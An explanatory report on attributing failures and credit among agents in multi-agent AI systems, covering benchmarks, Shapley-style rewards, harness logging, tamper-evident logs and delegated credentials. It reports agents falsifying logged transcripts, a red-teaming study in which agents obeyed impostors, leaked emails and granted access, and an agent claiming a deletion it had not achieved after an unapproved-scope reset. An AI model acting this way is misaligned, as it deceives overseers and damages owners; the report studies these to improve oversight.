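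Guo and colleagues study what happens when one agent uses another's work. Their method first estimates which earlier events each step depends on. It then checks whether the receiving agent used the information from those events faithfully, introduced a new error, or passed on or repaired an old one. The final judgement is based partly on these findings but may differ from them. In the presidents example, the check should attribute the error to the agent that misread the program, not to the program itself.

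Guo and colleagues also ran the old all-at-once method on the same decision model, Jev, that they used for their own.

| Method and model | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted | Agent, automatic | Step, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| All at once, Jev | 50.0% | 24.1% | 64.3% | 50.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, Jev | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |

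Both the judge and the method affect the results. With Jev, asking for the answer all at once found 24.1% and 50.0% of the steps, compared with 5.2% and 15.9% in the earlier table. Liao and colleagues' more elaborate method raised those earlier figures to 32.8% and 50.0%. A more elaborate method helped less with Jev, where checking the handovers added only 7 and 4 points. The comparison is rough because the two groups prepared the traces differently. The samples are also small. Liao and colleagues beat the previous best step score on the hand-crafted traces by 3.45 percentage points, which is two traces out of 58.

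In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small specialised model instead of prompting a large one. The model represents each step in the context of the steps before and after it, and builds a profile of each agent from the steps the trace attributes to it. It then uses the profile to reassess each step, since an edit that is normal for a programmer may be suspicious for a reviewer. The training data came from *AgenTracer*, which produced labelled failures by replaying traces with changes and by inserting faults.

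On 790 test traces from the same collection, this model named the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%. The best rival scored 75.2% and 52.7%. But on Who&When, without further training, the model scored only 45.7% and 20.1%. Still, when Jiang and colleagues gave its predictions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro as hints, DeepSeek's accuracy for steps on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5%.

### What a full trace adds

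The Who&When traces contain what each agent wrote, but not everything it read. If an agent makes a bad edit, a judge that sees only its output can't tell whether the agent misread its instructions or followed bad ones. Chen and colleagues estimate that the missing inputs make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the Who&When failures.

Chen and colleagues therefore built TraceElephant, a set of traces from 220 failed runs that includes the full input to every step, with software for rerunning the tasks. The traces come from three systems, one of which is a single agent whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components. They then hid parts of the traces from a judge that could search the traces and knew the correct result of each task.

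| What the judge could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system and its agents | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline improvement of 76% is the relative increase in accuracy at identifying the responsible step, from 17% to 30%. Letting the judge re-run the system from a suspected step raised this accuracy further, to 33.3%, so even with everything available the judge missed the responsible step in two thirds of the failures.

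Judges had particular trouble locating the mistakes that orchestrators typically make. In Magentic-One, failures were concentrated in the early steps, where the orchestrator plans and assigns the work. The judge identified the step that caused the failure in 8% of cases when it was in the first third of the trace, and in 52% when it was in the last third. A bad plan may look reasonable until a subagent tries to carry it out, and the error then shows up in the subagent's work.

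TraceElephant and Who&When scores can't be compared directly because the benchmarks use different rules for deciding which agent is to blame. In the invoice case, a judge that blamed A would be right on Who&When and wrong on TraceElephant.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers can get dependable labels by causing failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed traces, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful attempt and then inserting an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark includes only errors that turned success into failure. The label therefore doesn't rest on anyone's opinion, since the same task succeeded without the error. It does depend on the correction rule, however, so if a checker later misses the inserted error, the benchmark still attributes the failure to the agent that received it.

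Planted errors are also much easier to find. Guo and colleagues' method located 80.9% of them in Magentic-One traces, but only 31.0% of the natural errors in the hand-crafted traces, which come from the same system. Trace length may explain part of this gap. On the planted errors, accuracy fell from 78.8% in traces with four to seven agent steps to 56.1% in longer ones, and the hand-crafted traces have up to 130 steps. Planted errors may also stand out because inserted text often fits its surroundings badly.

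Magentic-One keeps a ledger of the orchestrator's instructions, and in 636 of 811 traces the planted error was the only event that didn't match its ledger entry. A judge could have found those errors by comparing each event with the ledger, without understanding the failure. Guo and colleagues removed the ledger before testing. A test that left it in would be a poor measure of how well a judge understands failures.

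### When experts disagree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a failure has one responsible step. The researchers hired three experts to review 289 failed traces independently and mark every step that helped cause the failure. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think the agents should have searched the web first and mark the decision to write a program as the mistake, while another might accept that decision and blame a later step.

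The researchers conclude that models scored low on earlier benchmarks mainly because the benchmarks required a single answer. When the researchers sampled a model several times, its answers covered many of the steps that different experts had chosen.

This argument is partly convincing, since a judge shouldn't lose points for a defensible answer. But a test that accepts several answers and allows several guesses is easier to pass. Ambiguity also can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues raised accuracy considerably just by showing the judge more of the trace. Their annotators agreed fairly well before any discussion, scoring 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

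### Testing a cause by running the task again

Most of these methods read a trace and judge what would have happened, including the last stage of Liao and colleagues' method, where a model judges what a repair would have done without anyone carrying it out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished trace can't distinguish what causes failure from what merely accompanies it. They want researchers to freeze the system partway through, change only the history that the agent sees, let the system continue, and compare the results.

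This could directly test whether a mistake about authorship caused a failure. One change they list is to keep a message word for word but attribute it to a different source. They cite an experiment in which models explicitly corrected wrong claims more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points, when the claims were moved out of the model's own reasoning and presented as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. In the invented repository, a developer could return to the moment when the orchestrator read "I put the settings file back the way it was", label the sentence clearly as B's, and see whether the orchestrator now restores the timeout. The developer would need to try each label several times, because the model's output varies.

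Restoring the exact moment is difficult because a snapshot can leave out something that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot behaved identically, but they differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The script's final result was the same in all cases, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

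A developer also has to decide whether to restore the files. If A's bad edit is still in the repository, removing the record of it from the orchestrator's context only tests the effect of knowing about the edit. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a coding benchmark, ChainSWE, in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each began from a correct repository, and 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs. An agent that fails after inheriting earlier repairs may have done nothing wrong itself.

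### Dividing the credit for a success

Credit assignment is the same problem for successes. It means dividing a team's result among its members according to what each contributed. Suppose a team has an orchestrator O, a worker W and a checker C, and its developers have measured how often each combination of these agents succeeds.

| Group | Success rate |
|---|---|
| W alone | 0.2 |
| O and W | 0.6 |
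| W and C | 0.4 |
| O, W and C | 0.9 |
| Any group without W | 0 |

Leave-one-out credit is the amount by which the success rate falls when one agent is missing. If *v* is the success rate of a group and *N* is the whole team, then

leave-one-out credit of *i* = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

This gives O 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, W 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, and C 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The three add up to 1.7, although the team's success rate is only 0.9. The method counts some of the success more than once, because O's planning is useless without W's work, and both get full credit for what they achieve together.

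Leave-one-out can also give agents too little credit. If a team has two equally good checkers, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero. The correction rule has the same problem when two mistakes are each enough to ruin a task.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids both problems. It credits each agent with the change in the success rate when that agent joins the team, averaged over every possible order in which the agents could join one at a time.

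| Order of joining | O's credit | W's credit | C's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, W, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| O, C, W | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| W, O, C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| W, C, O | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C, O, W | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C, W, O | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Each row adds up to 0.9, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. The general formula, as *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) gives it, is

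φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *n* is the number of agents and the sum covers every group *S* that doesn't include *i*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists three properties that make the division fair: agents that contribute equally get equal credit, an agent that contributes nothing gets none, and the shares add up to the team's result.

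In the example, O earns 0.23 without doing any of the work itself. This kind of credit measures causation, so an agent can receive it without making any of the successful edits.

The number of runs this method requires grows quickly with the number of agents. Three agents form eight groups, including the empty one, but ten form 1,024, and developers would have to run each group many times to estimate its success rate. Some groups, such as those without an orchestrator, are also hard to interpret, because someone has to decide what W receives in place of its usual instructions, and W's credit depends on that choice.

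### Rewards in training

Developers need to divide credit among agents when they train them by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts at tasks and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. If every agent gets the team's score, training also reinforces the useless actions that some agents took in a successful attempt.

One solution is to train only one kind of agent. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes Puppeteer, a 2025 system that trains an orchestrator to choose which subagent acts next and leaves the subagents unchanged. Any improvement must then come from better delegation, which also limits how much the team can improve.

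*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains orchestrator and workers together. A single model plays all the parts, with different prompts for the planner (its name for the orchestrator) and the workers. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of three parts:

reward = α × team result + β × own contribution + γ × valid tool calls

The team result is 1 if the planner's final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and everyone gets the same. The last part is an average score for whether the agent's tool calls were valid. To measure a worker's own contribution, the software masks that worker's part of the trace, keeps everything else, and scores the answer again:

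contribution of worker *m* = result with the full trace − result with *m* masked

A worker's contribution is 1 if the answer is right only with it, −1 if the answer is right only without it, and 0 if its presence doesn't affect whether the answer is right. The planner's contribution is the average of its workers' contributions, with negative ones counted as zero, multiplied by a constant λ. If one of two workers has a contribution of 1 and the other 0, the planner's contribution is 0.5λ.

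The paper calls this method Shapley-based, but the formula is leave-one-out, so it has the same weakness with duplicated work. Masking may make that weakness worse. If one worker has already repeated another's finding, the finding stays in the trace when the software masks the worker that discovered it, and that worker may get no credit.

Even so, the method seems to help. With an 8-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, it averaged 32.6 across four sets of research questions, against 30.8 for the best rival, which gave every agent the same reward. On one of the four sets, the score rose from 47.0 to 47.6 when only the planner received individual credit, to 48.0 when only the workers did, and to 50.8 when both did. Training increased the share of worker calls that helped from 11.0% to 13.0% and reduced the share that did harm from 5.5% to 4.4%. More than 80% of calls made no measurable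 difference, though leave-one-out would also count a call this way if another worker had done the same job.

### When the trace names the wrong agent

Masking relies on the trace to show which actions belong to which worker. Suppose A's edit made a task succeed and B's work contributed nothing, but the trace lists the edit under B. When the software masks B, the edit disappears and the answer becomes wrong, so B gets 1. A gets 0 because the answer is still right without the work listed under A.

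The mistake also affects attempts whose traces are correct, because the method compares each agent's reward with its rewards in other attempts at the question. It subtracts the agent's average and divides by the standard deviation. In an invented example, A and B make four attempts, and the first two succeed. A's edit is decisive in both successes, and B never makes a difference. With α and β set to 1 and tool calls ignored, A's rewards should be 2, 2, 0 and 0, and B's should be 1, 1, 0 and 0. If the trace of the first attempt lists A's edit under B, A's rewards become 1, 2, 0 and 0, and B's become 2, 1, 0 and 0.

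| Training signal | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, correct traces | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| A, edit listed under B in attempt 1 | +0.30 | +1.51 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| B, edit listed under B in attempt 1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

B's useless work in the first attempt now gets the strongest encouragement. In the second attempt, B's signal drops from 1.00 to 0.30, although B did nothing different and the trace of that attempt is correct. The planner's reward doesn't reveal the error, because the average of 0 and 1 is the same whichever worker gets the 1.

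Recording which agent took each action matters even when agents A and B are the same model, because training adjusts how likely the model is to take each action in the context where the trace places it. If the software puts A's edit in B's history, training makes the edit more likely after text that A never read.

When a harmful edit is recorded under the wrong name, the wrong agent is penalized. If A's mistake is recorded as B's, and masking B removes it and makes the answer right, B gets −1, and training discourages any sound work B did in that attempt. Similarly, software that credits a Claude Code fork with everything under its assistant tag would reward the fork for its parent's work as well as its own.

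Developers can avoid the problem by leaving B out and running the task again, since the result then doesn't depend on which agent each action is attributed to. But this requires a new attempt for every agent, which masking is meant to avoid. Masking needs a trace that records which run issued each action.

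## Logs that show which agent acted

A harness can record which run issued each action, since every tool call passes through it. But a developer can look this up later only if the harness logs identifiers that distinguish the orchestrator from its subagents, and some products have left these out.

### Why an agent's own account is not a record

Asking the agent is easier than reading a log. Nwaneri's *Who Said What to Whom* describes a developer who gave Claude Code an error message. Claude asked, "Commit these changes?" The developer asked which changes it meant, and Claude started committing. When the developer showed it a screenshot, Claude explained that it had confused the order of the turns because subagents were updating the conversation's history in the background.

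This explanation could be right, since it fits the late-March case, in which a subagent's notice arrived between Claude's question and its invented answer. But Claude could have come up with it from the screenshot alone, as any reader could. Models also explain things they never meant to do. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude made up a reason for having said "bread" after Lindsey altered its activations.

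A complaint on GitHub reports that Claude Code's subagents share one session identifier, and Nwaneri thinks this confirms Claude's explanation. However, the complaint is about how the harness labels its records. A shared label would make the explanation hard to check, but it wouldn't by itself lead a model to mistake its own question for an instruction.

An agent's account can still suggest where to look, and it may include a reason for an action, which a log of tool calls usually lacks.

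### The reverted file in two logs

Suppose the harness in the invented repository logs every tool call but labels each one only with its session, which covers everything that happens in one conversation with the user.

| Time | Session | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | s-41 | Edit `settings.yaml`: 30 → 60 |
| 10:04 | s-41 | Start an agent: "add a cache" |
| 10:04 | s-41 | Start an agent: "fix the failing tests" |
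| 10:31 | s-41 | Run the tests |
| 10:33 | s-41 | Edit `settings.yaml`: 60 → 30 |
| 11:05 | s-41 | Read `settings.yaml` |

The entry for 10:33 shows that one of the agents restored the old value, so the user didn't do it in an editor. It doesn't show whether that agent was the orchestrator, A or B. The test run two minutes earlier suggests it was B, but any of the three could have run the tests.

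The second log covers the same events in the same session, with more fields:

| Time | Run | Started by | Call | Action | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | root | The user | c1 | Edit `settings.yaml`: 30 → 60 | User approved |
| 10:04 | root | The user | c2 | Start run a: "add a cache" | Automatic |
| 10:04 | root | The user | c3 | Start run b: "fix the failing tests" | Automatic |
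| 10:31 | b | root, c3 | c9 | Run the tests | Automatic |
| 10:33 | b | root, c3 | c10 | Edit `settings.yaml`: 60 → 30 | Automatic |
| 11:05 | root | The user | c14 | Read `settings.yaml` | Automatic |

Run b restored the value, and the orchestrator had started run b with call c3 to fix the tests. No person approved the edit. If B had started a subagent that made the edit, a developer could use the "started by" column to trace the edit back through both layers.

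The call identifier connects a request to its result, so a developer can tell whether an edit took effect or the harness blocked it.

The log also has to record the resulting change, because a command doesn't always name the files it affects. If A had run the git command that returns every file to its last committed state, `settings.yaml` would not appear in a log of commands alone. Recording values before and after each call can also reveal changes made outside the harness. If the last logged edit left the timeout at 60 and the next read returns 30, the user or another program probably changed it.

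### Claude Code

Claude Code lets developers attach hooks, which are commands or small programs that the harness runs at set points, such as before every tool call. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook for a tool call receives identifiers for the session, the user's prompt and the call, along with the current permission mode. Inside a subagent, it also receives the subagent's identifier and type. All agents still share a session identifier, as in the complaint that Nwaneri cites, but developers can now tell them apart by the agent identifier.

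The fields common to all hooks don't include the agent's parent. This matters for a subagent two layers down, though not for B, which the main conversation started. Claude Code's traces do record the parent. A trace is a tree of spans, each of which records one operation, such as a tool call, and how long it took. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the agent, its parent and the call among a tool span's fields. Hooks receive the same call identifier, so a developer can use it to combine the two records.

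However, Anthropic describes tracing as a beta feature and leaves it off by default. Even with tracing on, Claude Code omits file paths and commands unless the developer turns on a second setting. Without that second setting, a trace would show that B edited a file at 10:33, but not which file.

The permission fields show whether and how the harness allowed a call, but not whether the call was part of the agent's assignment. Anthropic warns developers not to rely on the user fields to identify who asked Claude to act when it works in a shared channel under an organisation's common identity.

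Hooks can miss actions too. Anthropic points out that a hook attached only to the tools for editing and writing files doesn't run when Claude writes a file with a shell command. If a hook fails, the action normally goes ahead, so a change can happen without a log entry. A developer can configure Claude Code to block the action instead, but then a fault in the logging program can stop the agents from working.

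Developers also have to keep each subagent's file. *Inside the subagent trace file* explains that the main conversation's record contains a subagent's final summary and some totals, while the subagent's individual steps are in a separate file named after its identifier. A developer who saved only the main file would lose the record of B's edit.

### Cursor

In *subagentStart hook*, a developer reported that a June 2026 version of Cursor gives subagents their own identifiers, but that nothing in the events hooks receive connects these to the parent's identifier. The event that announces a new subagent has separate fields for the conversation and its parent, but both contain the parent's identifier. The subagent then works under a new identifier that the event doesn't include, so a conversation with three subagents looks like four unrelated conversations.

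In the invented log, the edit at 10:33 would appear under a conversation other than the orchestrator's. A developer could then rule out the orchestrator, but would have to guess from the timing and content whether the conversation was A's or B's.

Cursor's staff confirmed that developers can't rebuild the tree of agents from these events. They called this "a real gap, not intended behavior" and filed it as a bug. They had no date for a fix and gave none in their later replies.

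Users found related faults in a later version, 3.12.30. In *subagentStart/subagentStop report 4 different id fields with the same session_id value*, a user couldn't tell which prompt had led to a subagent because a field that should change with every prompt stayed the same. According to another report, *subagentStop never fires for background subagents*, background subagents produce a start event but no end event. For other subagents, the end event lacks the list of modified files described in Cursor's documentation. Staff confirmed these faults too, again without giving a date.

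The second report also shows that Cursor saves some of the missing information. It stores each subagent's transcript in a folder named after the parent conversation, so the file's location identifies the parent. But the file's name doesn't match the subagent identifier in the events, so a hook can't link a transcript to its subagent.

Some events can't be attributed even to a conversation. In *Cursor hooks intermittently emit empty conversation_id / session_id on tool-execution events*, a team that records agents' activity reports that some tool calls arrive with their name and input but with every conversation identifier blank.

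Confusing a subagent with its parent can cause damage as well as make a log inaccurate. thejustinwalsh (2026), in *fix*, describes a program that launched coding agents and treated the end of any subagent as the end of the main agent. When a research subagent finished, the program shut down the main agent's session and deleted its worktree.

### Standards for tracing agents

Many teams use agents and tools from several companies, so their logs have to be compatible. OpenTelemetry is an open project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines identifiers for the agent and the conversation, and standard names for operations such as creating an agent, invoking an agent and executing a tool.

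These conventions don't guarantee that a log will identify the run. They require the agent identifier only "if applicable", and their example has the form that OpenAI used for assistants, which were saved configurations that developers could reuse. If A and B came from one configuration, they could have the same identifier. In the April 2026 version, the tables for creating and invoking agents neither require nor recommend a field for the parent agent. A developer has to infer the parent from how the spans nest, which works only if every program involved passes on the trace's identifiers.

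The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, notes that they moved to their own repository in June and still had no official release by 21 August. Frameworks use their own labels. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a proposal for the website-building system Drupal, describes a thread tag that is the same whether a parent agent or one of its subagents made the call. It recommends replacing such tags with the OpenTelemetry fields.

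Even the word "session" means different things in different products. In NVIDIA's *Session IDs*, a guide to software for running models, a session is one agent's chain of reasoning and tool calls, so the orchestrator, A and B would have three sessions, whereas in Claude Code they would share one. A developer who matched the two products' session fields would therefore record the three agents as one. NVIDIA's software avoids this by using Claude Code's agent identifiers as session identifiers and recording the parent of each.

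Logs also have to cover what happens in outside services. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Suppose agents A and B both use it to change records in a company database. The database's MCP server receives the name of the application that sent each request, but the name is the same for both.

The July 2026 version of the protocol improves this indirectly. It removes sessions but standardizes the names of the fields that carry a trace's identifiers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the harness sends those fields and the server records them, a developer can match a change in the database to B's tool call. The new version also starts phasing out MCP's logging feature and recommends OpenTelemetry instead.

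Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, criticises the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for lacking built-in standards for tracing and logging. The criticism seems fair even after the July changes, because agreed field names help people combine two logs but don't require anyone to keep one. In March, MCP's developers listed audit trails among the problems companies were meeting, and expected to solve most of these problems in optional extensions. Their August roadmap prioritises giving servers a standard way to recognise agents and the narrower authority that an agent delegates to its subagents.

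### Commits in git

Some developers use Git's record of changes to make up for incomplete logs. One reader of Nwaneri's article found unrequested changes in a module and now checks the list of changed files before every commit. Another recommends that agents never commit their own work, so that a person reviews every change first. These practices make the history more reliable, but the history normally shows the person who made the commit, not the agent that edited the file.

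A harness could give each agent its own author name or add the run's identifier to the commit message. But git doesn't check that an author name is genuine, and it records only changes that someone commits, as the timeout edit showed.

### Protecting the log from changes

The agents involved in the July 2026 message board incident falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, so logs should be stored where agents cannot write to them.

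One protection is append-only storage, which allows new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted. If the harness immediately sends each entry to such storage on another machine, B can't later remove the record of its edit. Readers of the log still have to trust whoever runs the storage.

Hash chaining lets readers check the log for themselves. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and with a good function nobody can in practice find a different text that gives it too. A chain works as follows:

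1. The harness writes the first entry, *e*₁, and computes its hash, *h*₁ = *H*(*e*₁).
2. For each later entry, it computes a hash of the previous hash together with the new entry, *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).
3. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to someone who doesn't control the log.
4. To check the log, a reader recomputes every hash from the beginning and compares the result with that outside copy.

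If someone changes "b" to "a" in the entry for 10:33, the hash of that entry changes, and so does every hash after it. Without the outside copy, a person who controls the log could alter an entry and recompute the rest of the chain, or delete the newest entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. Git is similar in that each commit's identifier is a hash that covers the previous commit's identifier.

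A matching chain proves that nobody has changed the entries since the harness sent the outside copy, but not that the entries were accurate when written or that the harness recorded every action.

A digital signature adds evidence of where an entry came from. It uses a pair of keys, one private and one public:

1. The signer computes the hash of the entry.
2. The signer combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature.
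3. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the key and the entry.

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly that entry. If the orchestrator, A and B share that key, the signature doesn't show which of them signed. The same is true of signed git commits if every agent signs with the user's key.

Giving each agent its own signing key helps only if other agents can't use it. Agents often share a user account, so one may be able to read another's key. It is safer for the harness to keep a single key that no agent can access and use it to sign entries containing the run identifiers it assigned. The signature proves that the harness wrote the entry, but readers still have to trust that the harness named the right agent. For example, if Cursor signed its events, those with the wrong parent field would still have valid signatures.

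### Privacy, storage and readability

The contents of prompts, files and commands can reveal much more about a user than identifiers do. Commands, for example, may contain passwords. The events in the Cursor reports include the user's email address and the full text of the subagent's task. Anthropic leaves the contents of prompts and tool calls out of Claude Code's traces by default, and OpenTelemetry makes message contents optional.

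A harness can record a file's hash before and after each edit instead of its full contents. A developer could then find the edit that produced the current version of `settings.yaml` without keeping a copy of every version. Hashes don't hide the contents of short or predictable files well, though, because someone can hash likely contents and check for a match.

Contents also take up much more space. Claude Code's default limit for a single content field is 60 kilobytes, which would hold the identifiers for 200 entries at 300 bytes each. It cuts off anything longer, so even a log with contents may be incomplete. A company that keeps logs to meet a legal duty may need the contents, but identifiers and hashes are enough to show who changed the timeout.

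Searching a large log by file and run can quickly find B's edit, but finding out why several agents did something requires reading what they wrote. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Agents analysing a log can make the same mistakes about authorship as the agents in it.

### Letting agents read the log

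A log could also help agents while they work. Claude Code's hooks can add text to a tool's result before the model reads it. When the orchestrator opens `settings.yaml`, a hook could add a note from the log that run b last changed the file at 10:33 and that the orchestrator started run b with call c3. The orchestrator could then tell which run changed the file without relying on its memory, even after compaction.

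Even the lack of an entry would be more informative than a gap in an agent's memory. In the earlier example, the agents didn't remember restoring the timeout, but the chance that the user had done it was still only 45%. Suppose instead that the log misses 5% of the agents' edits and has no entry for this one. With the same starting chances (40% for the orchestrator, 40% for a subagent and 20% for the user), the weights become 0.02, 0.02 and 0.20, and the chance that the user did it rises to 83%.

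It is less certain whether agents would use this information well. In SWE-Touch, telling agents that the user had made an edit mostly didn't help them, and in the AI Village's sabotage game, one confident denial made other agents doubt accurate logs. A full trace helped the judge in TraceElephant, but it was analysing finished runs. None of these studies measured how often working agents misattribute changes with and without a log.

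A short note about the file in question is probably more useful to an agent than the whole log, which would fill its context with other agents' actions, many of them written in the first person. The note also has to identify the agent's own run, because any shared trace is of little use to an agent that doesn't know which run it is.

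## Who answers for what a subagent does

A good log can show that run b deleted some customer orders, but not who should explain this to the customers or pay for the loss.

Suppose the user in the invented repository is an engineer at an online shop who told the orchestrator to keep the tests away from live data. The orchestrator lost track of that instruction and told B to clear out the old orders before running the tests. B called a database tool that connects to the shop's live database unless the caller names another one, and the tool deleted 2,000 real orders.

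"Who is responsible?" could mean at least four things here.

| Kind of responsibility | What it means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | An action without which the deletion would not have happened | B's call, the orchestrator's instruction and the tool's default |
| Task | The job of preventing it | The orchestrator |
| Answerability | Owing someone an explanation | The user, to the shop's managers |
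| Liability | Having to bear the legal cost | The shop, and perhaps the tool's supplier |

The call is B's own by the run test, but that settles only part of the first row. B did the job it received. The user has to explain why agents could reach the live database, and the shop may owe its customers refunds even if nobody there was careless. Three of these kinds of responsibility follow distinctions the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew in his 1968 book *Punishment and Responsibility*.

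A manager who hears that "the subagent was responsible" may therefore learn only which run sent the command.

### The problem of many hands

Large organisations had this difficulty long before AI. In a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands. Because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he argued, it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results.

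Thompson preferred to judge each official by what that person contributed, and by whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He rejected two common alternatives. One blames the person at the top, who may have known nothing about the decision, and whose public acceptance of responsibility can be a ritual without consequences. The other blames the whole organisation, which treats the official who objected the same as the one who did the damage.

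The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in 1996, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She discussed the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of faulty software and design. She also warned against blaming the computer, because people may then stop looking for whoever could have prevented the harm.

When an orchestrator delegates to B, it makes the chain of contributors longer, but B can't resign, lose a job or face a court as Thompson's officials can. The harness's log should make causal responsibility easier to trace than in a ministry, but people still have to decide who bears the other three kinds.

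### Agents that obeyed people who were not their owners

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make six agents misbehave. Each agent had email, a Discord account, lasting memory and its own machine. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had only one owner, but several people and other agents could send it instructions. An orchestrator's subagents face a similar problem, though these agents were not subagents themselves.

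The agents often obeyed people other than their owners. A researcher who claimed to be short of time got an agent called Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another researcher took the display name of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash compared the account numbers and refused, but in a new private channel it accepted the name, deleted its own memory files and gave the impostor administrative access.

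Ash also reported work that it had not done. A researcher had asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it reset its whole email program, then said the secret was gone. Ash's owner could still see the message on the email provider's website, and Ash could not use its email until he reinstalled the software.

Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lay with the researcher, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers who allowed unrestricted commands, or the company that trained the model. The four kinds of responsibility give a partial answer. Ash issued the command and the researcher prompted it, so both were causes. The owner's task was to control access, and he also had to spend an afternoon or more repairing the damage. It is less clear who owed whom an explanation, since the researcher was taking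 part in an agreed experiment.

Another agent, Flux, saw its own messages in a shared channel under its account number and concluded that a second copy of itself had written them. It then published its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash correctly diagnosed the mistake but didn't intervene, and Flux took about six minutes to resolve it.

These cases prove that such failures happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for failures, and they ignored the security advice for their harness, OpenClaw, which isn't meant for agents that serve several people. The agents also resisted some attacks. For example, Ash refused to forge an email's sender no matter how the researcher described the request.

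### Credentials that name both the person and the agent

Ash accepted a display name as proof of authority. A credential is better evidence because a service can check it before acting. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access without sharing a password. The program receives a token, a signed statement of what it may do, and shows it to the service.

The simplest arrangement is to let every agent use the person's own account. If the user in the example had done this, the database's log would show that the user deleted 2,000 orders. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, compares this practice to giving someone else your password. It told the US government that investigators then can't determine whether the human or the agent acted, and its members had seen the practice at private equity firms. Sharing an account also lets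 B do everything the user is allowed to do, and the shop can't block B without blocking the user.

The alternative is delegation, in which the agent shows that it acts for someone else. The proposal in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) would let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and whether it has permission for the action in question. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, explains that a token can already hold an "actor" field alongside the identity of the person. OAuth's standard for exchanging tokens allows one actor field inside another, so B's token could look like this:

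| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Person whose authority is in use | The user |
| Agent acting now | Run b |
| Agent that delegated to it | Root |
| Permission | Delete rows in the test database |
| Expires | 11:00 |

To get this token, the orchestrator would send its own token to an authorisation server and request a narrower one for B. The server would check that B's permissions were no broader than the orchestrator's and sign the new token. When B called the tool, the live database would reject the request because B's token would cover only the test database.

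When the server issues the token, it has to check whether the orchestrator has the right to delegate to B. Under the exchange standard, a service bases its access decision on the person, the current actor and the permissions, and treats any earlier actors as information only. The database would therefore record the orchestrator's delegation to B without checking whether it was allowed.

South describes such chains as an open problem. Existing methods work well when one company controls the agents and the tools, but there is no clear mechanism for narrowing permissions as agents start further agents, especially across companies. People who face thousands of approval requests start approving them by reflex, so asking the user to approve each step doesn't solve the problem. No popular protocol supports an agent that works for a whole team whose members have different permissions.

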